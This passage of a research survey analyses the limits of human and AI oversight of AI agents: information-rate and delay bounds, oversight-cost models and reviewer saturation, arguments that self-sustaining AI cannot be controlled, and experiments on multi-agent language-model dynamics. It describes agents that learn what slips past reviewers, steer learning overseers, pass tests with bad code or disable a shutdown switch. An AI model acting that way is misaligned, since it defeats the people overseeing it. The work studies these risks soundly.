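Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits a second. They work out how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that such a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is again about 10 bits.

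The estimates for other activities differ by up to a factor of ten. The last column below shows how many of the 40 modes each estimate would cover at one step a second, calculated by dividing the estimate by log₂1.5.

| Activity | Bits per second | Modes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 8 |
| Responding to one of several signals | about 5 | 8 |
| Typing English | 10 | 17 |
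| Playing the video game StarCraft | 10 | 17 |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 47–76 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | 51–85 |

A person who processes 10 bits a second can't stabilise all 40 modes if the system takes one step a second. They could at one step every 2.4 seconds, and one step a minute would use only 4% of their capacity. The rate at which people read would be enough even at one step a second, but reading doesn't include choosing a response, so the experiments in which people respond to signals are probably closer to what an overseer does.

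Several of the estimates are also based on experts' performance. The average typist in the data behind the typing estimate typed 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), or about 4 bits a second by the same calculation.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the newspaper that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But Sauerbrei accepts the argument for conscious tasks, and overseeing agents is mostly conscious.

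Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that the 10 bits measure only the slowest and most compressed part of behaviour, the choice of what to do next. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides to turn a face, then uses practised movements and touch to turn it. An overseer's single decision could likewise have large and detailed effects if other people or machines carry it out. Jiang doubts that direct brain–computer interfaces would make decisions much faster, because people would still have to form and confirm them, but leaves open how fast people form plans internally.

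### What delay does

People also respond late. During a 30-second delay, a mode that grows by 20% a second becomes about 237 times larger (1.2³⁰). Kostina and colleagues prove that a constant delay does not change the minimum number of bits needed to stabilize the system. But the corrections have to be larger by the same factor as the mode.

A deviation may grow too large for a human controller to reverse before the controller responds. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% a second and the controller can push it back by at most 10 units a second. A deviation of 50 units grows by 10 units a second, so the controller can only reverse smaller ones. If the controller takes 30 seconds to respond, the deviation must be below about 0.2 units when the controller notices it. With a response time of 10 seconds, the limit is about 8 units.

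New disturbances also build up during the delay. If they can be as large as one unit a second, a regulator who knows exactly what the state was 30 seconds ago knows the present state only to within about 1,200 units either way. More detailed reports would not help unless they also arrived sooner.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares people in this position to a chief executive who lives far more slowly than the company's staff. Rate limits that slowed the agents to a tenth of their speed would cut the required bits per second to a tenth and reduce the growth over 30 seconds from 237-fold to 1.7-fold. Delay will often be the more serious limit for fast agents, because growth during a delay is exponential in the agents' speed, while the required data rate is only proportional to it.

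### A model of what oversight costs

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, model how much effort it takes for oversight to keep up with a system. By control they mean the power to allow or block what the system does, not to steer it. They use Ashby's law to require that the overseers' variety be at least as large as the system's, which they define as

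Vₐ = log₂(1 + M·S)

Here M is the system's scope, the size of the space of tasks it works on. S is its capability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of that space the system covers.

The overseers' variety rises with spending and falls as staff leave, standards drift and developers update the models. The spending needed to keep up is proportional to Vₐ. Because capability (S) can't exceed 1, this spending has an upper limit proportional to log₂(1 + M), which depends on scope (M) but not on capability. When M is 1,000, raising S from 0.1 to 1 raises Vₐ from 6.7 to 10 bits. Raising M to a million doubles the maximum Vₐ to 20 bits.

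Li and Lu also assume that oversight decays faster once it has fallen behind. Suppose that Vₐ is 10 bits, and that oversight loses 10% of its variety a year while it keeps up and 30% a year afterwards. Spending that adds slightly more than 1 bit a year maintains adequate oversight, but restoring it after a lapse requires spending that adds more than 3 bits a year. An organisation that cuts its oversight budget too far may therefore be unable to restore adequate oversight by returning to the old budget.

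Most of this comes from assumptions. Li and Lu chose the formula for Vₐ and the faster decay, and they assume the productivity of oversight spending is constant. They have not estimated the model's constants for any real organisation, and they say none of their claims has been verified on a real system.

The cost evidence that Li and Lu cite conflicts with their logarithmic formula. Measured audit costs grow as a power of scope, M^b, with b between 0 and 1, and Li and Lu acknowledge that their formula will underestimate costs at large M. If b were 0.5, expanding the scope from 1,000 to a million would raise the cost about 32-fold, while their formula predicts that it would only double.

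Even the logarithm of M may be large for groups of agents. If scope has to include every combination of the agents' behaviours, M grows exponentially with the number of agents, so its logarithm grows in proportion to that number. For the hundred agents with eight behaviours each, the logarithm is again 300 bits.

Li and Lu cite two randomised trials of journal peer review in which a single review detected between 21% and 30% of problems. At those rates, 8 to 13 independent reviews are needed to reduce the chance of missing a problem to 5%. A sample of 240 accepted changes in four large open-source software projects had about 1.3 reviewers per change on average. Journal reviewers have a different job from people who oversee AI agents, so the exact numbers may not apply to AI oversight. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss different things, so more reviews are needed if they share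 blind spots.

### Giving people less to handle

A controller doesn't have to respond to every disturbance. If the regulator in the first table accepts any price between 0 and 1, two responses are enough for all four pushes. The data-rate theorem likewise requires no data for modes that fade on their own. An overseer has to match only the variety that would otherwise affect something people care about, which may be far less than the variety in everything the agents do.

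Overseers can also watch a group as a whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd and dog who move a herd without controlling each sheep. Watching the total would work for the imitating sellers but not for the contrarian ones, whose differences would keep growing even if a regulator held their total at exactly zero. An aggregate measure is therefore safe only if whatever it leaves out is stable or harmless, and that may stop being true as the agents adapt.

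*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers who oversee coding agents already simplify in this way. When they reviewed finished work, they skimmed it, used the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. The study describes these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But these shortcuts can mislead developers if the agent departs from its plan or passes the tests with bad code.

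Organisations can divide the work. *The CASE Framework* follows the management theorist Stafford Beer, who proposed increasing the variety of responses available to the people in charge and reducing the variety of situations that reach them. It recommends that each team oversee its own agents within limits set for the whole enterprise. Three people could share the 40 modes, each handling about 7.8 bits a second, if each could act on some modes without disturbing the rest. Otherwise they would have to coordinate, which would use some of that capacity.

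Sending more decisions to the same person can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guard programs for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. In its model the reviewer tires, and safety is highest when the guard refers only some of the actions. This result comes from modelling, not from experiments with people. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem, "oversight saturation", in which reviewers trust the system too much, approve requests by reflex and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge its work. They warn that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

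### Overseers that also adapt

AI overseers could extend a person's capacity much further, because they can read and respond at the agents' speed. The person would then set the overseers' rules. Wang and colleagues, building on Ashby's work, recommend a similar division for a single agent, in which a fast inner loop handles routine disturbances and a slow outer loop revises the goal when the inner loop keeps failing. A human in the outer loop would need to keep up only with the overseers' drift. If that drift had 40 modes, each growing by a factor of 1.5 a day, the human would need 23.4 bits of information a day.

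However, an overseer that adapts becomes part of the system that people have to control. Suppose that at each step a pricing agent moves halfway towards twice its overseer's setting, while the overseer moves halfway towards minus twice the agent's deviation. Either would settle without correction if the other stayed fixed, but together they overshoot, and their swings grow by about 12% a step. Stabilising one such pair takes 0.32 bits of information a step, and 40 separate pairs take 12.9. At one step a second, that is more than the 10 bits a second a person can handle.

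An overseer that responded half as strongly would avoid this problem, and a designer could find that out by testing the pair. But if both keep learning, the strength of their responses may change after the test.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives a method for deciding where in a network of AI systems to use scarce human or AI review. Its results assume that agents do not adapt strategically to the reviewer, that the reviewer's catch rate stays fixed, and that errors at different points are independent. Agents that learn what gets past the reviewer could undermine the first two assumptions. The third may fail if many agents or overseers are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes.

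Agents might steer an overseer that learns from their behaviour, much as the controller in rock-paper-scissors steered its opponent. Li and Lu say oversight must remain independent of the system it checks, meaning the system's own optimisation must not determine what the overseers do. An AI overseer trained to earn the same rewards as the agents would probably violate this condition.

Chin and colleagues describe a further trade-off for any subordinate. More freedom gives the subordinate more variety but also more ways to depart from its superior's goals, and rules that keep it aligned reduce its effective variety. An AI overseer with enough freedom to handle unfamiliar behaviour may therefore need more oversight itself.

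Li and Lu leave open whether AI auditing could become more productive as the audited systems become more capable. If it did, oversight might keep pace indefinitely, but they say only evidence from real systems can settle the question.

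## Arguments that self-sustaining AI systems cannot be controlled

Some researchers believe that no overseer, human or artificial, could keep up forever with AI systems that maintain themselves. Remmelt Ellen, who leads projects at the research programme AI Safety Camp, and Ellen's mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, make the most far-reaching claim. They argue that an AI able to sustain itself without people would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, even if it started with exactly the goals its builders intended.

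### Nine steps from limited control to extinction

In *Limits to Control*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) defines a fully autonomous AI as any assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself without humans or other living things. Ellen considers such an AI safe if, for hundreds of years, conditions on Earth stay within the range that people need to survive. No present system fits the definition of full autonomy, because people still build and repair the chips, factories and power plants that AI depends on. The argument is about a future machine economy, not the GPT-4 pricing agents.

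Ellen and Landry describe control as a loop. A controller detects the machinery's effects, models the surroundings, simulates what will happen next, compares that with what should happen, and corrects the difference. Every stage is incomplete, since sensors miss things, models simplify and corrections take time. An AI that tries to keep its own effects in line with human values needs this loop as much as a human overseer does. Chin and colleagues distinguish three ways to lose control: failures of the control loop, insufficient variety and misaligned goals. Ellen and Landry's argument rests on the first two, so they think it applies even to an AI with good goals.

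*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps:

| Step | Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate or act on its surroundings | Information |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects it cannot foresee | Information |
| 3 | Some of these effects make parts of the machinery promote growth more than intended | Selection |
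| 4 | Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals | Selection |
| 5 | Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system can have | Information and selection |
| 6 | Parts that best meet their own needs gradually replace the rest | Selection |
| 7 | Machines and living things need incompatible conditions | Physical |
| 8 | Machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Physical and selection |
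| 9 | The machinery expands until it has destroyed all biological life | Conclusion |

Suppose an update to a data centre's scheduling software happens to reserve slightly more electricity for the servers that run it. Those servers spend more time running, so they pass on more copies of the update. Nobody planned this, and the software doesn't need a goal of surviving. The argument therefore differs from the familiar worry that an AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

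Ellen and Landry call the result *substrate-needs convergence* because the parts converge on whatever conditions their physical material, or substrate, needs. For instance, silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and chip-making uses chemicals deadly to people. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years, partly because machines can copy code and build parts much faster than organisms reproduce.

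*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can, even in principle, be compatible with biological life, so the only safe course is not to build one. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* claims only that the argument is plausible. It compares harmful variants to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses, and leaves open whether an AI would be better or worse at suppressing such variants than a human body is at suppressing cancer.

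### Whether selection must defeat control

Ellen and several commenters agree that the argument depends most on step 5, which says that preserving the goals takes more control than any system can have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* does not try to prove this step. Ellen argues that control and selection both work through feedback, but selection can act on every effect the machinery has, while control can act only on effects that the controller can detect and correct. Ellen also argues that more intelligence doesn't help, because it takes more components, and the number of possible interactions between components grows faster than the number of components.

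This argument resembles the claim that people lose control once a system has more dimensions than they have inputs. Both have the same gap, because a controller can ignore effects that fade by themselves and only has to suppress the growing ones faster than they spread. Suppose harmful variants of a component spread 10% faster per generation than the standard version, and inspectors remove a fraction d of them each generation. Their number relative to the standard version is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d), so they die out if the inspectors catch more than about 9% of them.

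Ellen's best reply is that inspection is a form of selection, because it removes the variants that inspectors recognise and leaves the others to spread. If one component in a million has the same 10% advantage and inspectors can never recognise it, such components make up half the population after about 145 generations. The argument therefore depends on whether some harmful kind of change escapes every inspection. A variant that spreads uses more hardware and electricity, which an inspector could measure without understanding the code. But the harm might instead come from many small changes in how components connect, leaving no single variant to count.

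*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supports step 5 with an analogy from physics. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because errors in tracking its molecules average out, but the orbits of three bodies that attract one another are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't simulate the consequences of its actions. That is a good argument against long-range forecasts, but control doesn't always need them. The James Webb Space Telescope stays near an unstable balance point between the pulls of the Sun and the Earth because its operators correct its drift with small rocket burns every few weeks.

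Step 5 is also meant to hold for every type of system. Eslami and Yu's stability conditions show that an agent can change itself and still be controllable, although nobody could determine the constants in those conditions for machinery that interacts with the whole world. A proof of step 5 would therefore have to rely on something more specific about AI or its surroundings.

### Could a well-aligned AI protect itself?

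Commenters on LessWrong, a forum used by AI safety researchers, point out that a capable AI with good goals would understand this danger too. It could keep many copies of its goals and compare them. If it had ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption between hourly checks, and any intact copy could restore the others, the chance of losing all ten within the same hour at any point in 500 years would be about 4 in 100 trillion.

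Ellen answers that redundancy works when engineers know what counts as an error. A flipped bit is easy to define, a computer virus is harder, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a neural network can go wrong. Learning machinery also keeps acquiring functions that its original safeguards were not designed to handle. A perfect copy of the goal would not reveal that a newly learned component had started to work against it. This is a fair criticism of the copying scheme, but the problem is recognising harmful effects, and Ellen has not shown that every possible AI must fail at that.

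One commenter objected that the argument assumes an "incompetent superintelligence", an AI far more capable than people that somehow doesn't put enough effort into monitoring itself. The reply was that the AI would lack the competence, but only because the task is impossible for anyone, so more effort wouldn't help. This reply assumes step 5. Another commenter noted that people, despite their flaws, run many systems with very low failure rates, so small errors need not build up until the whole system fails.

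Ellen also argues that a machine that keeps modifying itself passes through more and more states, so if only a tiny fraction of the available paths are safe, it will presumably leave them sooner or later. A constant risk of 0.1% a year does add up to a 39% chance of at least one failure in 500 years. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 10%, however long the machine runs. Commenters who expect AI to become better at managing its own risks are in effect predicting such a decline. Nobody has evidence about the actual rate, because the machinery doesn't exist yet.

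### Human societies as a counterexample

A proof that no adaptive population can control itself would seem to apply to humans too, since humanity is a large population that learns, changes itself and has nobody in charge. Yet people have not made the Earth uninhabitable. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* answers that people depend on the environment they damage, so a society that ruins its surroundings suffers, which pushes other societies towards restraint. Machines made of different materials would not be restrained in this way.

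That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend mostly on step 7, the physical conflict between machines and life, rather than on the limits of control. Ellen accepts this to some extent, saying that substrate-needs convergence would apply only partly, if at all, to bioengineered creatures doing the work of advanced AI. The physical conflict is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. The furnaces in a chip factory are deadly inside, yet people live in the same city and have computers running in their homes. Conflict on a planetary scale requires the factories to keep expanding without limit, so the argument again depends on whether anything can restrain them.

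A commenter cited India's sacred cows as an example of lasting restraint, since most Hindus have refused a convenient source of meat for thousands of years. Ellen replied that this is a short time in human evolution, and that cows and people need much the same conditions. Among machines, restraint would have to be almost universal, because even a small group without it could keep growing. The Hindu tradition has lasted much longer than the hundreds of years that Ellen's argument covers, although machines might go through far more generations in that time.

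Ellen gives a similar answer to the suggestion that machines could move to other planets. A population doesn't decide as one, so some machines would stay and spread. The commenters' strongest response is that other machines would have reasons to stop them. Unrestrained competition would threaten almost every AI, so those with long-term interests might enforce rules that protect the weak, including people. Ellen doubts that such rules would last, because machines would look after their own needs first and humans would have little to offer them. This disagreement is about which institutions machines would build, and theorems about control can't resolve it.

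### Proofs that complete control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collects arguments and evidence from several fields in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One argument uses Arrow's theorem, a result from the study of voting that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. An AI meant to obey humanity would therefore have no fully satisfactory way to work out what humanity wants.

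*Limits to the controllability of AGI* gives Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest area. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them. Yampolskiy argues that none of these provides both control and safety, because a car that obeys literally can carry out a disastrous order, while one that uses its own judgment takes the decision away from the passenger.

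Yampolskiy's proof that safe explicit control of AI is impossible uses a paradox in which someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. The proof is sound, but it shows only that no machine can carry out every order a person could put into words. A human employee couldn't follow this order either, and an overseer loses nothing by not giving it.

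Many of the other proofs also concern complete control. Sawsan Haider, a researcher at Cambridge, defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Haider argues that results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem make it impossible, and that developers should stop pursuing it. The halting problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

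These theorems apply to methods that must give the right answer for every program, so they do not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a limit of this kind for gatekeepers that screen AI agents. A gatekeeper can still block everything unsafe if it is allowed to block some safe programs too. A 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, proposes building AI from operations already proved to be aligned, instead of testing arbitrary systems afterwards. If a system keeps learning, though, each change would need its own proof, and a proof about code applies to the physical world only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate.

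Some recent work treats impossibility results as trade-offs, including *Fundamental impossibility results in AI safety* by Mattsson and colleagues, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites. When a theorem shows that several desirable properties can't all hold at once, a designer can choose which to give up. For example, an overseer might accept false alarms or a less useful AI in return for a guarantee about what matters most.

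### Aguirre's slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) lists five things that people need for meaningful control of an AI:

- They can understand it.
- They can change its goals.
- They can set limits on its behaviour.
- They can override its decisions.
- They can shut it down in an emergency.

This standard is much more useful than full predictability. A firm with a simple pricing agent can meet most of it, even if nobody understands exactly why the agent chose a particular price.

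Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not meet the standard with a superintelligence. First, they would be competing for control against a faster and more capable opponent. Second, even without a conflict, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. Third, competition between developers, economic pressure to delegate, and AI systems that spread by themselves would undermine any safeguards people built.

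The slow-CEO analogy illustrates the second reason. The chief executive experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400, or ten 40-hour weeks of work. A ten-minute briefing takes them more than eight hours. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but find ways to work around the executive, because otherwise they could get almost nothing done. The executive keeps the right to override them, but most decisions are out of date before they arrive. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects superintelligent systems to run hundreds of times faster than people, so the gap could be wider than in the analogy.

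A slow executive could still set standing rules or appoint deputies who work at the company's speed. With deputies, control would depend on their loyalty, as it does with AI overseers. Aguirre argues persuasively that the executive couldn't supervise the company in detail, but he doesn't rule out enforcing some simple limits. An emergency shutdown, for example, takes only one decision, though it works only if the company can't disable the switch before the executive acts.

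Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. An AI that did exactly what was good for people without taking their orders would be aligned, but nobody would control it. Some commenters on Ellen's posts want such an AI, because they expect people to lose control of superintelligence and hope to give it good goals first. Aguirre's first two reasons don't rule out this plan, but Ellen and Landry argue that good goals will not last, which would rule it out if they are right.

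Aguirre thinks people might, in principle, be able to build controlled superintelligence from formally verified systems, whose properties they have proved mathematically, if they expanded its abilities gradually and with extreme care. Aguirre thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

### One system or many

Yampolskiy's paradox, the halting problem, and Aguirre's arguments about conflict and speed apply even if there is only one AI. Arrow's theorem does too, but it requires several people with different preferences. Aguirre's argument about competition depends on there being many developers, and it becomes stronger if AI systems can copy themselves.

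Substrate-needs convergence requires a population, but its members may be the parts of one AI. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* makes no assumption about whether one AI dominates or many compete. The limits on sensing and simulation in steps 1 and 2 would apply even to a single machine that never copied anything, but selection needs variants that persist or multiply at different rates. A designer who could prevent inherited variation would therefore stop the argument at step 3. That may be feasible for a fixed machine with standard parts, but it is hard to do in machinery that must learn and adapt to maintain itself.

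The selection steps apply more naturally to groups of separately owned agents, because nobody has the authority to inspect or remove all the variants. Firms already copy software that makes money and drop software that doesn't. This selection doesn't require self-sufficient machinery, but people can still stop copying the software or change what gets rewarded.

### What has been formalised

Ellen compares long-term control of a learning machine to perpetual motion. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would violate a specific law, such as the conservation of energy. Ellen and Landry have no comparable law for step 5, which compares the control needed with the control available, and nobody has measured either. A commenter similarly argued that the considerations suggest practical difficulty rather than logical impossibility, since one can imagine simple worlds in which an intelligent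 system does manage its own evolution. Ellen replied that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be true, but the argument would then be a judgement about risk, which could change as engineering improves.

*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, says that nobody had yet written the argument as a theorem in mathematical notation. Landry had set it out in a mix of computer programs and specialised language that other researchers could not easily check. Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for work on the long-term future, needed about eight hours of conversation to understand the version the project wanted to formalise.

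That version represents the AI and its control system as functions that turn one string of bits into another. These functions differ in complexity and in "hashiness", which is how thoroughly they mix information. In a very hashy function, changing a single input bit changes about half the output bits in a seemingly random way, so a controller has no better method than trial and error for finding an input that gives a safe output. If one output in a million is safe, this takes about a million attempts on average. If the function merely copies its input, the controller can choose a safe output at once.

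The model could specify precisely when control takes too many resources, but any conclusion about real AI would depend on how hashy the AI's effects are. Engineers usually try to build systems whose effects are not hashy at all. One sceptical commenter expected the project to end with something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, which concerns how well a controller must model what it controls. Ellen regards both as real limits but wants a stronger result, that AI would be uncontainable even under conservative assumptions about hashiness.

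The project's plan was to draft a paper by the following April and then extend the model from uncontainability to extinction. In June 2025, researchers met at the University of Louisville for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, where Sandberg was due to speak on whether the theoretical limits "actually tell us anything". The reading list included two forthcoming papers, one by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron on control limits, and one by Richard Everheart on a logical framework. Neither appears to have come out by early December 2026.

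## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Researchers can already test small groups of language-model agents in the laboratory, without waiting for a self-sustaining machine economy. In most of these experiments, the model's weights stay the same and the agents adapt only through their context, as the GPT-4 pricing agents did. Such an agent loses any information that drops out of its prompt, so the experimenter can set exactly how long its memory lasts.

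### What one agent's messages do to another

Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for 200 rounds. They compared four conditions: neither agent read the other's messages, only the first did, only the second did, or both did. They repeated each condition with ten sets of random seeds, at two levels of randomness in the model's word choice. A classifier labeled each round's output as a failed generation, as D (a category defined in the classifier's code), or as other.

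At the less random setting, about 4% of an isolated agent's output fell into category D. The share was about 25% for an agent that read the other's messages and about 4% for the agent that only sent them. The results reversed when the agents switched roles. When both agents read the other's messages, both produced much more category D output.

Li and colleagues also replaced the live sender with a recording of a third copy of GPT-2. The gap between listener and sender was then 22 percentage points, compared with 21 for a live sender. When the listener instead read more of its own earlier text, the gap was only 3 points. So the change came from reading another agent's text, which is an input in control terms, and did not require feedback between the two. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to steer one agent than about what happens when agents keep reacting to each other.

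The messages also stopped the listener from getting stuck. Its rate of failed generations was 60 points lower than the sender's. But the difference in category D remained when Li and colleagues excluded these failures. Chat models, which fail this way much less often, may respond differently.

The order of the messages mattered too. In one example, GPT-2 received five prewritten questions, the last about whether vaccines are bad, and answered that they are. When it received the same questions in reverse order, it answered that vaccines are good, and then answered the questions about hurting people mostly by repeating "No". A controller may therefore fail to get the result it wants if it sends the right messages in the wrong order.

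### Committees that diverge after small changes

Galla and Farmer's simulated players could behave chaotically, but they followed a simple scoring rule. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) looked for similar sensitivity to small changes in committees of language models. Five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote a new one and stated its preferences among three options.

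The researchers first removed chance by running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a machine configured so that exact reruns gave identical transcripts. They then wrote 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios, with the same facts but small differences in wording or formatting. In nearly all scenarios, the committees' average preferences moved further apart as the discussion went on, and the final decision often changed. Decisions often changed less frequently when the agents gave a single independent judgment instead. The wording had some effect by itself, and discussion tended to amplify it.

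Commercial models gave different results even when the prompt stayed the same. Shimao and colleagues ran each type of committee about 20 times on one health scenario, with randomness set to zero, and fitted an exponential curve to the distance between runs. The last column shows how much that distance would grow from round 3 to round 20 at their fitted rates.

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Growth in distance |
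|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Five different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Five different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Shimao and colleagues do not claim that this is chaos, and 20 rounds would hardly be enough to establish it. The growth is slow. If the fastest case were a single linear mode, stabilising it would require only 0.14 bits of information a round under the data-rate theorem. An overseer who read each round as it happened could probably keep up, but one who saw only the final recommendation would not know that a trivial rewording might have reversed it.

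A designer can also reduce the growth itself. Cutting each agent's memory from 15 earlier arguments to three lowered the growth rate in all four scenarios tested. In committees with assigned roles, removing the chair, who sums up the discussion, lowered the growth rate in five scenarios, but the effect was clear in only two.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, examined where such divergence can begin. Five agents running the same model again deliberated for 20 rounds, on a question about health financing. At each step the model chose the token with the highest score, so a tiny change could alter its choice when the runner-up's score was close. They slightly changed the model's internal activations once, at a selected token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. At least one did in 604 of 5,120 attempts at close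 choices and in none of 2,560 attempts at clear ones.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the committee's discussion continue after 15 of the changed texts. All 15 transcripts remained different from the original, but only four of the changes affected the agents' preferences or the decision, and only three affected the final decision. This proportion does not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers selected these cases and the nudges were artificial. They also had no single agent for comparison, so they cannot say whether such changes have larger effects in a group.

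Ott and colleagues' method for controlling chaos acts at moments when a small push has a large effect, and close choices resemble those moments. Shimao and colleagues suggest adapting the method to committees. Both studies changed where a discussion went, but neither tried to bring it to a chosen decision, which steering would require.

### How few variables describe a group

A group's effective dimension may be small, even when its transcript is long, if a few variables are enough to predict the group. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for such variables in groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer over five rounds after reading one neighbour's previous answer. They tested each of three models on ten cases, with three runs per case.

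In classical models of opinion, people move towards an average of one another's views, so nobody can end up outside the range of the starting opinions. Llama-3.1-70B broke this rule. In 77% of its runs, some agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than ten points above every agent's starting value. In one run it climbed from 0.60 to 0.93. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden "anchor", an opinion that keeps pulling on the agent whatever its neighbour says:

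new opinion = old opinion + a·(neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + b·(anchor − old opinion)

They estimated a, b and the anchors from the transcripts, and b averaged about 0.34 to 0.36 in all three models. If every agent had b = 0.34, the neighbours' effects would cancel in the group average, and the gap between the average opinion and the average anchor would shrink by 34% a round, leaving an eighth of it after five rounds. In a group that followed this equation, opinions would eventually stop changing, so the attractor dimension would be zero.

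The equation predicted new runs less well. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in round-to-round changes, compared with about 5% for the classical models. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than the classical models, and for gpt-oss-20b it did worse than a constant guess. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the evidence for the anchor comes almost entirely from one model.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, studied larger groups. Thirty agents, all running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, posted messages about climate change, gun control or vaccines on a simulated network. Another model scored each post from −1 to 1. Probine and colleagues then fitted equations in which an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its initial opinion and one opinion shared by the whole group.

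The shared opinion mattered most. Including it cut the error in predicting the group's average by 81–88% for Llama and by 56–66% for Qwen3. For Gemma, it usually reduced the error too, but slightly increased it on the topic of climate change. Initial opinions had little influence, and agents barely favoured neighbours who agreed with them. Estimating a separate strength for every link in the network, instead of a few weights for the whole group, improved predictions of new runs slightly at best and sometimes made them worse.

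Having few parameters does not by itself make the dimension low, because a rule with few parameters can still produce complicated motion, as the two-route traffic game showed. The fitted weights are more informative. Apart from a small pull from the initial opinions, they shrink the largest distance between any agent's opinion and the shared one by at least 17% to 38% a step, depending on the model and topic. All 30 opinions would therefore settle at fixed values, so the attractor dimension would again be zero.

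This is evidence against the idea that adding agents necessarily adds independent motion, but only for what Probine and colleagues measured. They reduced each post to one number, which hides any change in its arguments, topics or style. The shared opinion also did little to improve predictions of how widely the agents' views were spread. In the fitted equations, small differences shrink, but Shimao and colleagues saw them grow in policy committees, so neither result holds for language models in general.

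The fitted weights also give a rough estimate of how well a controller could steer these agents through their neighbours. The table shows how much weight an opinion would have in an agent's eventual view if the controller held all of that agent's neighbours at that opinion.

| Model | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 21% | 49% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5% | 1% | 11% |
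| Qwen3 | 33% | 16% | 44% |

On gun control, a controller could barely change a Llama agent's opinion by surrounding it with agents that held a different one, but could move a Gemma agent about halfway toward theirs. An operator who can replace the model has more influence, because that changes the shared opinion for every agent at once.

### How a minority can overturn a convention

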